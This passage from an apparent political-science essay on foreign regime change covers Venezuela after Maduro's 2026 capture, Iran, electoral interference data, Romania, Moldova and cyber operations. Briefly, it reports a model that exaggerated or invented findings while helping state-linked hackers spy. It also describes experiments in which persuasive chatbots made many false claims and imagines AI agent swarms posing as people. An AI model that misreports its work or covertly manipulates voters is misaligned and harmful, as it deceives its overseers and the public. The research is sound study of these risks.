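|---|---|---|
| Overt | Afghanistan, 1839: Britain invades and installs a new emir | Japan, 1945: American occupiers draft a constitution |
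| Covert | Iran, 1953: the United States secretly backs a coup against Mossadeq | Chile, 1984–89: the United States supports a transition to democracy (doubtful) |

The Afghan case is overt because Lord Auckland, the governor-general of India, published a manifesto in 1838 explaining why Britain meant to put Shah Shuja on the throne. Shah Shuja had last ruled in 1809, too long before for his return to count as a restoration.

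A good example of covert institutional change is much harder to find. To overthrow a ruler, an intervener may need only some money, a few agents and a group of willing officers. Rebuilding a state takes years and requires people to draft laws, train police and register voters, and the local population soon learns who employs them. These people also need authority. Japanese ministers accepted an American draft constitution because they knew an occupying army backed it, and an anonymous adviser would have had no such power over them.

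Outsiders can build some institutions quietly, especially those that work in secret. American officers helped the shah of Iran set up SAVAK, his secret police, in 1957. But this was four years after the coup, and it looks more like help for an ally than part of the regime change.

There may also be more covert institutional changes than the records show. If an intervener hid its part well, historians will credit local politicians with the new institutions. Some interveners also change methods partway through. In South Vietnam, the United States secretly backed the coup against Diem but openly sent thousands of advisers.

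### Chile, 1984 to 1989

O'Rourke counts American policy towards Chile in these years as covert support for a democratic transition. Augusto Pinochet's constitution required a referendum in 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years. American money helped pay for voter registration, opinion polls and a parallel vote count that would let the opposition expose fraud. Pinochet lost by about 56 to 44 per cent, and the opposition's candidate, Patricio Aylwin, won the presidential election the following year.

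Registering voters and checking the count are steps towards changing how a country chooses its rulers, so the effort was at least partly institutional. It is much less clear that the effort was covert. Congress publicly voted a million dollars for the National Endowment for Democracy to spend in Chile, and the American ambassador openly met opposition leaders. Some of the work had to be public to succeed, since a parallel count deters fraud only if the government knows about it.

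Downes would not count the case, because Pinochet lost a vote. Chilean politicians also negotiated the constitutional amendments of 1989 among themselves. If this is the best example of covert institutional change, the category has almost no cases.

### The capture of Maduro

In Venezuela, the United States openly removed Nicolás Maduro, who had been president since 2013, but left his government in place. In the July 2024 election, the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, won more than twice as many votes as Maduro, but the government suppressed the result. The authorities had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, from running.

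As Downes and O'Rourke recount, the Trump administration spent the first half of 2025 negotiating with Maduro. It then turned to threats, doubling the reward for his capture to $50 million and sending 10,000 troops to the region. On 15 October Trump told reporters that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela. Downes and O'Rourke thought this gave up the main advantage of secrecy and invited half measures, "too overt to be deniable and too limited to be decisive".

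Early on 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. They took the couple to the warship USS Iwo Jima on the way to New York, where Maduro faced charges including narcoterrorism. According to the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*, Trump then said "We are going to run the country" until there could be a safe transition.

Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as acting president on 5 January. The United States did not install its own administrator, as it had in Iraq. *Understanding and Anticipating Venezuelan Government Actions*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, describes panic among the Venezuelan elite and uncertainty about the succession until American signals led the country's institutions to confirm her. According to Phenomenal World's *Bolivarian Twilight* (2026), Trump was already talking to cooperative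 officials in Caracas when he made his announcement.

Washington therefore passed over both González and Machado. Downes and O'Rourke had pointed out that about a third of Venezuelans remained loyal to Maduro, including the people who controlled the security forces. An opposition president would have needed either their consent or a large American force for protection. Rodríguez came from Maduro's government, which probably made her easier for them to accept.

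### What Washington wanted, and what changed

The first American demands concerned oil and foreign policy more than democracy. Two days after the raid, Trump said elections would not take place soon, according to Brookings, an American research institute. In late January the National Assembly rewrote the oil law to give private companies a larger role. La Verdad's *Machado respalda presidenciales para el 24 de julio de 2027* (2026) reports that the United States now supervises the revenue from Venezuela's oil sales. In September the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, went to Caracas for the signing of new agreements with the oil companies Chevron and Eni.

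Venezuela also ended its subsidies to Cuba, and hundreds of Cuban soldiers, intelligence officers and bodyguards reportedly left, according to GIS Reports, a geopolitical analysis service. It quotes a Venezuelan commentator who says the country's armed forces now cooperate with the American military against drug cartels.

Some of Maduro's senior officials lost their posts. In March Rodríguez replaced Vladimir Padrino López, who had been defence minister since 2014. Oliver Blanco is the new foreign minister. The National Assembly passed an amnesty law in February, but in late November Machado said that the government still held more than 400 political prisoners and that "the repressive system remains", according to Perfil's *Machado confirmó que Venezuela tendrá elecciones en 2027* (2026).

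Washington might have obtained some of these changes without the raid. Downes and O'Rourke cite reporting that Maduro offered in 2025 to open oil and gold projects to American companies, redirect oil exports from China to the United States, and cut back contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms. American officials may have doubted that he would keep his word, but the offer makes it harder to attribute the whole change in oil policy to his removal.

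### The plan for an election

American pressure for new institutions became more definite in August, when talks began in Caracas between Rodríguez's government and opposition members of the National Assembly elected in 2015. Singer (2026), in *A new Supreme Tribunal for Venezuela, rushed and without clear rules*, writes that the State Department built the process and that it runs outside the Venezuelan constitution. The two sides first agreed to replace the whole Supreme Tribunal, the country's highest court. In October they agreed to hold a presidential election but set no date. Péchy (2026), in *Venezuela e oposição concordam em realizar eleições presidenciais com apoio dos EUA*, reported that the election might not take place until 2028.

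Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out the next steps on 9 November, according to El Día's *Venezuela renovará el Tribunal Supremo y el Consejo Electoral antes de elecciones* (2026). New justices would take their seats in mid-December, and a new electoral council would follow soon after. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, and Venezuela would have six months to organise the election. Rubio also wanted the millions of Venezuelans abroad to be able to vote, which would require consulates in the United States to reopen.

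The plan is already running late. In October the government expected a vote on the justices on 11 December, but *Venezuela Court Shortlist Due Near 17 Dec* (Mann, 2026) reported that even the shortlist would not be ready until about 17 December, with two more stages to follow. According to *80% de los jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan* (Montero), sixteen of the twenty sitting justices have applied to stay. Several of the court's members are under American sanctions.

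As of 5 December, the election had no official date. Machado, who returned to Venezuela on 25 October after about ten months abroad, has supported holding it on 24 July 2027. A group of volunteer election specialists proposes seating the electoral council in February and voting on 24 October. If Rodríguez declared the presidency vacant in February, Rubio's six months would end in August. Rodríguez has promised an election but said in late October that a date on the calendar did not measure the country's "political horizon", according to 24 Horas' *Delcy Rodríguez descarta elecciones a corto plazo* (2026).

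The constitution is stricter than this plan. Mendoza (2026), describing the volunteers' proposal in *"VOTE" propone cronograma electoral 2027*, explains that a vice president may stand in for an absent president for 90 days, and for 90 more if the National Assembly agrees. After that, the absence becomes permanent and the country must hold an election. Counted from Rodríguez's oath, the 180 days ended in early July.

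### Which type of regime change was it?

Some supporters of the raid deny that it was regime change. The Vandenberg Coalition's *Venezuela & Operation Absolute Resolve* (2026), a paper by an American advocacy group, argues that Maduro was not the lawful president and that the United States was right to arrest him as a criminal suspect. Neither point matters under Downes's definition, because Maduro exercised power, a foreign government removed him by force, and Venezuela remained formally sovereign. The foreign-policy scholar Emma Ashford, interviewed in Mother Jones' *What Trump’s Venezuela Attack Means for the World* (2026), likewise saw the raid as a change of leadership, though it was "ostensibly" a criminal case.

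The removal was also overt, since Trump announced it within hours. It is less clear whether it changed the ruling elite, the administration or the institutions enough to meet O'Rourke's definition. In January the United States removed only the leader and accepted his deputy. A strict coder could decide that this changed too little, although Trump's talk of running the country suggests a larger aim.

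Whether the case is leadership or institutional depends on when the coder looks and on what counts as evidence.

| Judged by | January 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Leadership, with elections put off | Mixed, with oil and elections both on the agenda |
| Effort | Leadership | Moving towards institutional |
| Result | Leadership | Leadership, since no new court or electoral council is in place |

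Judged by the intervener's effort, the most workable test, Venezuela is moving towards institutional change because the United States itself is designing the court's replacement. In this respect it is doing more than it did in Guatemala in 1954. Appointing new justices through the American-designed process would probably be a concrete step, and an American-sponsored election certainly would be. The new oil law doesn't count towards institutional change because it changes who profits from the oil, not how Venezuelans choose or restrain their rulers.

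A court with new seats but mostly the same justices would be hard to classify. The United States would have made an effort to change the court, so a coder who ignored results might have to record an institutional change even though the same people still held power. One solution is to require that the intervener press for institutions that could plausibly rule against the government, whether or not they later do.

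Venezuela's case resembles Panama's but differs in who replaced the ruler. American troops invaded Panama in 1989, and its ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered and went to prison in the United States. His replacement, Guillermo Endara, came from the opposition and took the oath on an American base while the fighting continued. *Regime change in Venezuela*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that the two cases "could not be more different" as genuine regime change. Javier Corrales, in *Venezuela Needs Regime Change* (2026), writes that the United States "removed the dictator but kept the dictatorship".

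Both use "regime" in its ordinary sense. For Downes, Venezuela is a regime change even if the dictatorship survives.

### How soon a coder can decide

Coders could record on the first day that the removal in Venezuela had happened and was overt, but they need much longer to judge how much institution-building there is. Eleven months after Japan surrendered, it had held a general election and its parliament was debating the draft constitution. At the same point, Iraq had an interim constitution but had not held a national election. In Afghanistan, an assembly had confirmed Hamid Karzai as interim leader, but the country had not adopted a new constitution or held an election. After eleven months, Venezuela most resembles Afghanistan, which later became an institutional case.

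It therefore makes sense to code Venezuela as a leadership change for now and to review that coding after a fixed period, perhaps five years. The period has to be the same for every case. Otherwise coders might wait longer for countries where they expect an election, which would make institutional changes look more successful than they are.

Downes would count a second regime change if the United States forced Rodríguez out with another threat of attack, but not if she lost an election.

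### Iran

On 28 February 2026, eight weeks after the raid on Caracas, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. In March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, appointed his son Mojtaba. Iran's elected president kept his post, but Khamenei was the effective leader, so his death meets Downes's definition.

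Downes and O'Rourke had written four months earlier that the United States had never removed a foreign leader through air power alone. They doubted that bombing would do so in Venezuela, partly because leaders are hard to find and armies rarely stage coups while fighting a foreign enemy. In Iran, bombing killed the leader, but there was no coup, and the government chose his successor by its own procedure.

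Iran and Venezuela therefore both look like overt leadership changes in which the new ruler came from inside the old system. But Rodríguez cooperated with Washington, while Iran kept fighting under Mojtaba Khamenei. One likely reason for the difference is that American officials had found people in Caracas who would work with them. Removing a leader, even quickly, evidently does not give an intervener control over the next one.

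### Warnings and hopes

Most scholars of regime change were sceptical. Good Authority, a political science site, summed up the research since the invasion of Iraq as showing that neither overt nor covert regime change works. Hein Goemans, who helped create the Archigos data, said in the University of Rochester's *After Maduro’s capture, what comes next for Venezuela?* that the army had propped up Maduro and had no reason to give up power suddenly.

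In CNN's *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026), Downes warned that an immediate success can become a failure much later, citing Iran after 1953. He also thought that kidnapping leaders in office was a bad idea, if not illegal, and asked how Washington would react if China or Russia did the same.

Before the raid, Downes and O'Rourke had considered threats, air strikes and a full invasion, which by one estimate would need at least 50,000 troops. The United States instead seized Maduro and left. The Venezuelan army stayed intact, which avoided one danger they had described, that a defeated army would scatter and start an insurgency. The raid also left in place the armed groups and security officials who could resist a transition. Recorded Future regards the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, as Rodríguez's most dangerous rival. She may have to satisfy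 both him and Washington, a version of the problem of two masters.

Others saw a chance for democracy. In *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy*, Tarre (2026) argued that the threat of force and control over oil gave Washington extraordinary leverage, and that Washington had to decide whether to use it for a real transition. Polls cited in the Journal of Democracy found that most Venezuelans in the country approved of the operation, and about 80 per cent expected politics to improve within a year. In November, Americas Quarterly's *A Crucial Test for Venezuela's Talks* (2026) said an independent court could be a first real step if the process was transparent.

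Unlike Afghanistan and Iraq, Venezuela also has the advantage of an opposition that had recently won a national election by a wide margin. Its supporters did not need an occupier to organise them. But approval of Maduro's capture is weak evidence that the people who still control the security forces would accept losing an election.

An intervener that prefers a dependent ruler usually does so because voters might choose someone hostile. That concern is weaker in Venezuela, because Machado has sought American help for years and would probably be friendly to the United States. But she has also criticised business deals with people linked to the old government and demanded openness about oil investments. An elected president might reopen agreements that Rodríguez signed, which gives Washington some reason not to hurry the election.

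## Influence campaigns and cyber operations as means of changing a government

The United States sent soldiers to remove Maduro, but a foreign power can also try to change who governs without sending troops, by swaying an election or hacking the systems a state depends on. A government brought down this way usually loses a vote, so Downes would not count its fall as a regime change, though O'Rourke includes secret American help in elections. The evidence on elections is by far the strongest because it covers more than half a century of real votes, while the evidence on AI comes mostly from experiments.

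### Foreign help in elections

Dov Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016) studies partisan electoral interventions. In these, a state deliberately acts to help or hurt one side in another state's coming election, in a way that carries or risks significant costs for either country. Examples include paying for a campaign, spreading forged documents about a candidate, and publicly threatening to cut off aid if the other side wins. The definition excludes help that is open to every party and the work of private campaign consultants.

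Levin found 117 such interventions by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia between 1946 and 2000. They affected about one in nine of the 938 competitive national elections held in those years. To estimate their effect, he added foreign interventions to a standard statistical model that predicts the governing party's vote share from factors such as economic growth and the party's previous result. On average, the side that received help gained about three percentage points. A shift of that size from the winner to the loser would have changed the outcome of seven of the fourteen American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012.

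Levin calls an intervention overt if the average voter in the target country knew about at least some of the important acts and their purpose, and covert if not. O'Rourke's test is whether the intervener acknowledges its role, so an unacknowledged operation that newspapers exposed before the vote could be overt under Levin's definition but covert under O'Rourke's. Levin classifies nearly two-thirds of the interventions in his data as covert.

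| Estimated gain for the aided side, in percentage points | All elections with data | Matched elections |
|---|---|---|
| Any intervention | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Overt only | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Covert only | 2.3 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |

Levin thinks overt help works better than covert help because a great power can promise or threaten more than any local politician. Voters can respond to an offer of aid only if they hear about it. An intervener that has to hide its role must limit what it does, and may give too little help.

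The gap between the effects of overt and covert help is less certain than the averages suggest. Going by Levin's standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from about 1 to 10 points for overt help and from slightly below zero to 5 for covert help, so the ranges overlap a great deal. The interveners also did not choose their methods at random. They usually took advice from the party they were helping, which knew how voters would react. In Thailand in 1969, the politicians receiving American money insisted on secrecy because a leak "would destroy them", while Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, pressed for open American support in 1953. Open help may do well partly because interveners use it where voters already like them. If so, a government that switched from secret to open help elsewhere might do worse.

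Ten interventions combined open and secret help. They seem to have gone badly, but there are too few to be sure. Levin suspects that the candidates who asked for both kinds of help were unusually likely to lose. Boris Yeltsin started with 8 per cent in the polls before winning re-election as Russian president in 1996 with heavy American support.

Great powers may back parties that would have won anyway, as the CIA may have done in Italy and Japan. Levin argues that likely winners tend to refuse foreign help because it limits their freedom in office and may embarrass them later. One of the main candidates in Venezuela in 1958 turned down an American offer because he was confident of winning. Levin's results also held when he compared only similar elections, but he matched them on factors such as economic growth, which are only a rough substitute for opinion polls in showing who was ahead.

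Yugoslavia in 2000 is probably the clearest case linking an intervention to the fall of a ruler. The United States backed Vojislav Kostunica against President Slobodan Milosevic and publicly promised, a few days before the vote, to lift sanctions if Milosevic lost power. Kostunica won 51.7 per cent in the first round. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, Levin estimates that without American help he would have had about 46.5 per cent to Milosevic's 43.4, which would have forced a second round. Milosevic might then have stolen the election, as he had before. Instead, mass protests forced him to accept defeat. The intervention worked because Yugoslavs were willing to protest over the result, which no foreign government could have arranged by itself.

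Foreign help usually harms the aided side in a country's founding elections (its first competitive ones), according to a summary of Levin's later book, *Meddling in the ballot box*. An intervener that removes a dictator and then tries to get its favourite elected may therefore reduce that candidate's chances.

Levin's data stop in 2000 because evidence of secret operations takes years to emerge, so they include nothing from social media. He has also studied the 2016 American election, when Russian hackers stole Democratic Party documents that WikiLeaks then published. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* reports his findings that people who looked at the documents were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, and that many people in swing states had searched for them. He concludes that the leaks gave Trump his victory in the electoral college. This is possible, since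 the margins in the deciding states were tiny. But people who already disliked Hillary Clinton had more reason to look for the documents, so their existing views probably explain part of the correlation.

### Experiments with AI persuasion

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can randomly choose who talks to an AI system. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports one of the largest such experiments, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

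The average setup moved opinions by 9.4 points. A system combining all the most persuasive features would move them by an estimated 16 points or so, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a widely feared technique, added less than one point. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect. The models that made the most checkable claims were the most persuasive, but a larger share of their claims tended to be false.

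Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Further training could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on records of earlier conversations to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small, freely available model was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. A government therefore doesn't need the best AI to run a persuasive chatbot.

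People's votes for national leaders seem harder to shift than their opinions on issues. Lin and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by about two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by more among people who initially favoured the opponent. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

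Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects in Massachusetts reached double digits. Voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, which would explain much of the difference. An intervener trying to change a government usually needs to change preferences that voters have already thought about a lot, like those about Trump, and these moved least.

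*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the much larger British experiments, tailoring also had no clear advantage, but conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

The newest experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

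| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. Its advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat it. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. How much they thought the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

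### From a paid conversation to an election

Vargiu and Nai compare the shift of two to three points in the American experiment to the effect of political advertising, which they say changes vote choices by less than one point. Two to three points is also close to Levin's average for foreign interventions. But Levin measured the share of votes that parties received in an election, while Lin and colleagues measured how people rated candidates just after a conversation. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 20 has moved ten points but will still vote for Trump.

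In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The participants were discussing policies, however, and nobody asked them to vote.

The experimenters also paid people to have the conversation. Outside a survey, most people will not spend fourteen minutes arguing about politics with a stranger's chatbot, and those who would often have firm opinions. If these conversations win over three in every hundred voters and a foreign power holds them with 5 per cent of the electorate, its candidate gains 0.15 percentage points. To match Levin's estimate of 2.3 points for secret help, the foreign power would have to talk to about three-quarters of all voters.

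The effect also fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the American experiment, about a third of the shift remained after a month. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them.

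Participants also heard from only one side. In an election, they would hear from rival parties, journalists and friends, and perhaps from a chatbot arguing for the other candidate. In the American experiment, participants had been told that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this may have made them resist, but it is unclear whether a foreign government's chatbot would be more or less persuasive if it hid its purpose.

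The strongest reason to think some of the effect would carry over is that AI has also changed what people do. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave less than 7 pence more. But giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than abandoning a political party, and the researchers found no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

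Reaching people may also become easier. Hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without anyone paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that chatbot companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A foreign power that controlled a chatbot voters already used would not need to find them and start a conversation. No experiment has yet measured how such control would affect an election.

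### Groups of AI agents

Some researchers worry more about thousands of AI agents working together than about one chatbot's arguments. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026), describes networks of AI agents that pose as people, each with a lasting identity and a memory of earlier conversations. The agents could join online communities, test which messages work, and adjust their behaviour together with little human supervision.

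Such a network could make an unpopular opinion look common. People are often influenced by what others seem to think, so a fake majority might sway someone who never reads a full argument. This would avoid the main weakness of the chatbot experiments, which is that people have to agree to a long conversation. It would also be harder to detect than older bot networks, which posted the same text from many accounts.

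The article bases its warning on what the technology can do and doesn't measure an effect on votes. Real networks would face practical limits, because platforms can demand proof of identity and a fake account still has to attract an audience. The danger is probably greatest in small communities and for little-known candidates, because a few hundred accounts can look like a movement in those cases.

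### Romania, 2024 and 2025

Romania is the best-known case in which an online campaign for an obscure candidate affected who governed. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had criticised NATO and praised Vladimir Putin, came first in the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. Most polls had put him far behind, and he had declared no campaign spending. His support had spread largely through TikTok.

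On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released summaries of intelligence reports. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The agencies thought the campaign resembled Russian operations elsewhere and that a state was behind the cyberattacks. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

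The published documents gave good reason to think that someone had broken campaign rules by paying for hidden promotion, but they contained little direct proof that Russia had organised it and no estimate of how many votes it had won. Nobody showed that the attacks had altered the count. Romanian journalists then reported that tax investigators had traced money for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was in government at the time and had its own candidate. If so, part of what looked like foreign interference was a domestic campaign that helped a candidate it was not meant to help.

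In January 2025, the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, considered the general question of when a court may annul an election. It accepted that online campaigning can justify annulment in exceptional cases, but said that the court should not rely on classified intelligence alone and should explain how the violations affected the result. The Romanian judgment did little of this. The judges may still have been right about what had happened, since an intelligence agency may have evidence that it can't publish.

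The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. In the first round, on 4 May 2025, another nationalist, George Simion, won 41 per cent, far more than Georgescu had received. The mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, who supported the European Union and aid to Ukraine, then beat Simion in the second round with almost 54 per cent. Simion's result suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist candidate regardless of what happened on TikTok, although anger at the annulment may have added to his vote.

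If Russia was trying to install a friendly president in Romania, it failed. It may still have benefited, because many Romanians came to distrust either the election or the court that cancelled it. The affair also shows that a suspected intervention can have major consequences even when its effect on voters is unproven, because the court's decision did more to determine who became president than the online campaign can be shown to have done.

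The Romanian evidence mostly concerned paid influencers, coordinated accounts and the way TikTok recommends videos. AI was a small part of it, and its role is better documented in neighbouring Moldova.

### Moldova, 2025

Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a secret network that paid people to post propaganda against the governing party, which favours joining the European Union. The organisers had links to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman who lives in Moscow. They offered participants about 170 dollars a month and taught them to use ChatGPT to write their posts. The BBC identified at least 90 TikTok accounts in the network, which had received over 23 million views since January. Moldova has about 2.4 million people.

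The governing party still won just over half the vote and kept its majority, though with fewer seats than before. Moldova had prepared for Russian interference after a very close referendum on European Union membership the previous year, and its authorities excluded two pro-Russian parties shortly before the vote. These measures make it impossible to say whether the governing party would have done better without the propaganda.

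AI played a modest role in this campaign. It did the writing for untrained people, but the organisers still had to recruit and pay them, which allowed a reporter to infiltrate the campaign. A network of AI agents would have involved fewer people who could expose it.

### Why hacking rarely changes a government

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer explains why cyber operations have achieved less than many people expected. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which an intruder secretly gets into an opponent's system and turns it against its owner, as spies have long done with ministries and political movements.

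Maschmeyer argues that an intruder running a cyber operation has to trade off how fast it produces results, how intense its effects are, and how much control the intruder keeps over them. Improving one tends to make the others worse. Learning how a well-protected system works takes time, so a fast operation will probably be weak or unreliable. An operation that affects many targets at once may spread to the wrong ones. The intruder also has to stay hidden throughout, because a victim who notices can often shut the operation down.

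He tested this on five disruptive operations against Ukraine, which he attributes to hackers sponsored by Russia. The operations should have been easy, because Russia was one of the world's leading cyber powers and had spies inside Ukrainian institutions, and Ukrainian industry used Russian technology.

| Operation | Preparation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers failed for up to 20 hours but were working again before the vote |
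| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data loss across the country measurably reduced economic output |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption |

Only the 2014 operation directly targeted the choice of a ruler. After President Viktor Yanukovych's government collapsed that February, Ukraine unexpectedly called a presidential election for 25 May, so the hackers had to work quickly. They damaged the election commission's computers four days before the vote, and a group calling itself Cyber Berkut claimed to have destroyed them. But the hackers had overlooked the commission's backups. The election went ahead, and most observers accepted the result.

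NotPetya is the only one of the five operations that Maschmeyer thinks had a measurable strategic effect. It spread well beyond its intended victims, and he argues that it did so much damage because the hackers had lost control of it. Even then, the Ukrainian government stayed in office.

Over the same period, Russia changed who governed Crimea, but hacking played no part. Pro-Russian groups organised protests, and unmarked Russian soldiers supported them and helped take over the region before the Ukrainian government could react. Cyber operations may be more useful in support of soldiers than on their own, and they reportedly helped soldiers in the American raid on Caracas in 2026.

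Five operations in one country are a small sample, and all were meant to disrupt something. None involved stealing and publishing documents, as in the United States in 2016, which can affect an election without breaking anything. Healey objected in a 2022 reply that Maschmeyer had ignored several important factors when he judged cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that they can serve many purposes but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, they are especially poorly suited to regime change, because few goals matter more to an intervener and an election or crisis sets the timetable.

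The war since 2022 mostly supports him. According to highlights of Lawfare's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, most cyber operations have made no strategic difference, with a few exceptions such as the failure of the Kyivstar telephone network in 2023. Hackers also seem to be combining their work more often with traditional methods, such as recruiting insiders.

### Whether AI loosens the trade-off

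AI is most likely to make hacking faster. Much of the delay in Maschmeyer's cases came from the time skilled people needed to study unfamiliar systems, and AI can do some of this work quickly and on many targets at once. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. But only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings.

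AI systems have become much better at hacking in 2026. An intervener could now plausibly prepare an operation like the one in 2014 in less time, or use the same two months to study the commission more carefully and find the backups. This would ease the conflict between speed and intensity. It might also improve control, because some of the failures in Ukraine were simple mistakes that a more thorough attacker would have avoided.

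Other limits on control have little to do with skill. In both attacks on the power grid, Ukrainian staff restored the supply by hand, which better hacking would not have prevented. Using AI against many targets also gives more people a chance to notice the operation, and defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will probably vary between countries. Poor states have always been the easiest to overthrow, and those with old software and few specialists could fall further behind.

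Complete control of a computer system would not give an intervener control of a government. Hackers who stop a vote count delay the election but do not decide who takes office. If they secretly change the count, the false result has to hold up against paper ballots, observers, opinion polls and the suspicion of the losing side, and the army and civil service have to accept the winner. AI therefore seems likely to help interveners disrupt governments before it helps them choose new rulers.

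### More attempts, less influence

In his contribution to the reviews by Rovner and colleagues, Jon Lindsay offers a hunch that technology will lead to "more attempts at influence yet less influence". He reasons from O'Rourke's finding that governments choose covert action when they don't care enough to use open force. If technology makes interference easier still, governments that care even less would try it. They would give up sooner, and their targets, who have everything to lose, would resist harder. Lindsay suggests that a government that discovers such an attempt should take some comfort, because a more determined enemy would have done something worse.

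He also thinks that the institutions a modern state relies on make interference easier to begin but harder to complete. A country with many news sources, parties and computer networks gives outsiders many ways to interfere, but none that alone determines who governs.

Russia's operations in Ukraine were numerous but mostly failed, and the campaign in Moldova did not bring down the government. Levin's results are consistent with this, since open promises and threats seem to move more votes than secret help. Cheap AI can write a promise of aid, but voters will believe it only if the foreign government can afford to pay.

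The strongest objection to Lindsay is that AI makes attempts cheaper without making them worse. Low-budget campaigns usually had fewer and less skilled people, but now a government unwilling to spend much can use a system that argues better than a champion debater. Determined governments get the same tools and have no reason to try less hard just because others are also trying. AI may also make large operations easier to keep secret, because they no longer need a large number of people who might talk.

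Even if Lindsay is right that each operation will have less influence, total influence could still grow if cheaper tools lead to more attempts. Ten attempts that each have a 30 per cent chance of changing a government will succeed three times on average, whereas fifty attempts with a 10 per cent chance each will succeed five times on average.

No one has yet shown that AI gives one side this kind of advantage in a real election. The experiments compared an AI persuader with human ones, but did not test it against an equally good AI arguing the other side. If both sides have similar systems, their efforts may largely cancel out. But a party can't count on a rival foreign power to supply such a system, since Levin found only seven elections in which the United States and the Soviet Union helped opposing sides. Lindsay's argument is weaker where one government has a large lead in AI and its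 target has no good system of its own, or where the target's citizens get their information from the intervener's system.

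## Control through dependence, with the ruler left in office

A foreign power that can make the sitting ruler comply does not need to install a new one. Neither Downes nor O'Rourke counts such cases as regime change. Yet the foreign power may gain as much influence as it would through regime change, and perhaps more, because imposed rulers often turn against their patrons.

### Clients, puppets and indirect rule

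Writers often use "client state", "puppet government" and "indirect rule" loosely for such relationships. The terms differ mainly in who chooses the ruler and what happens if the ruler disobeys.

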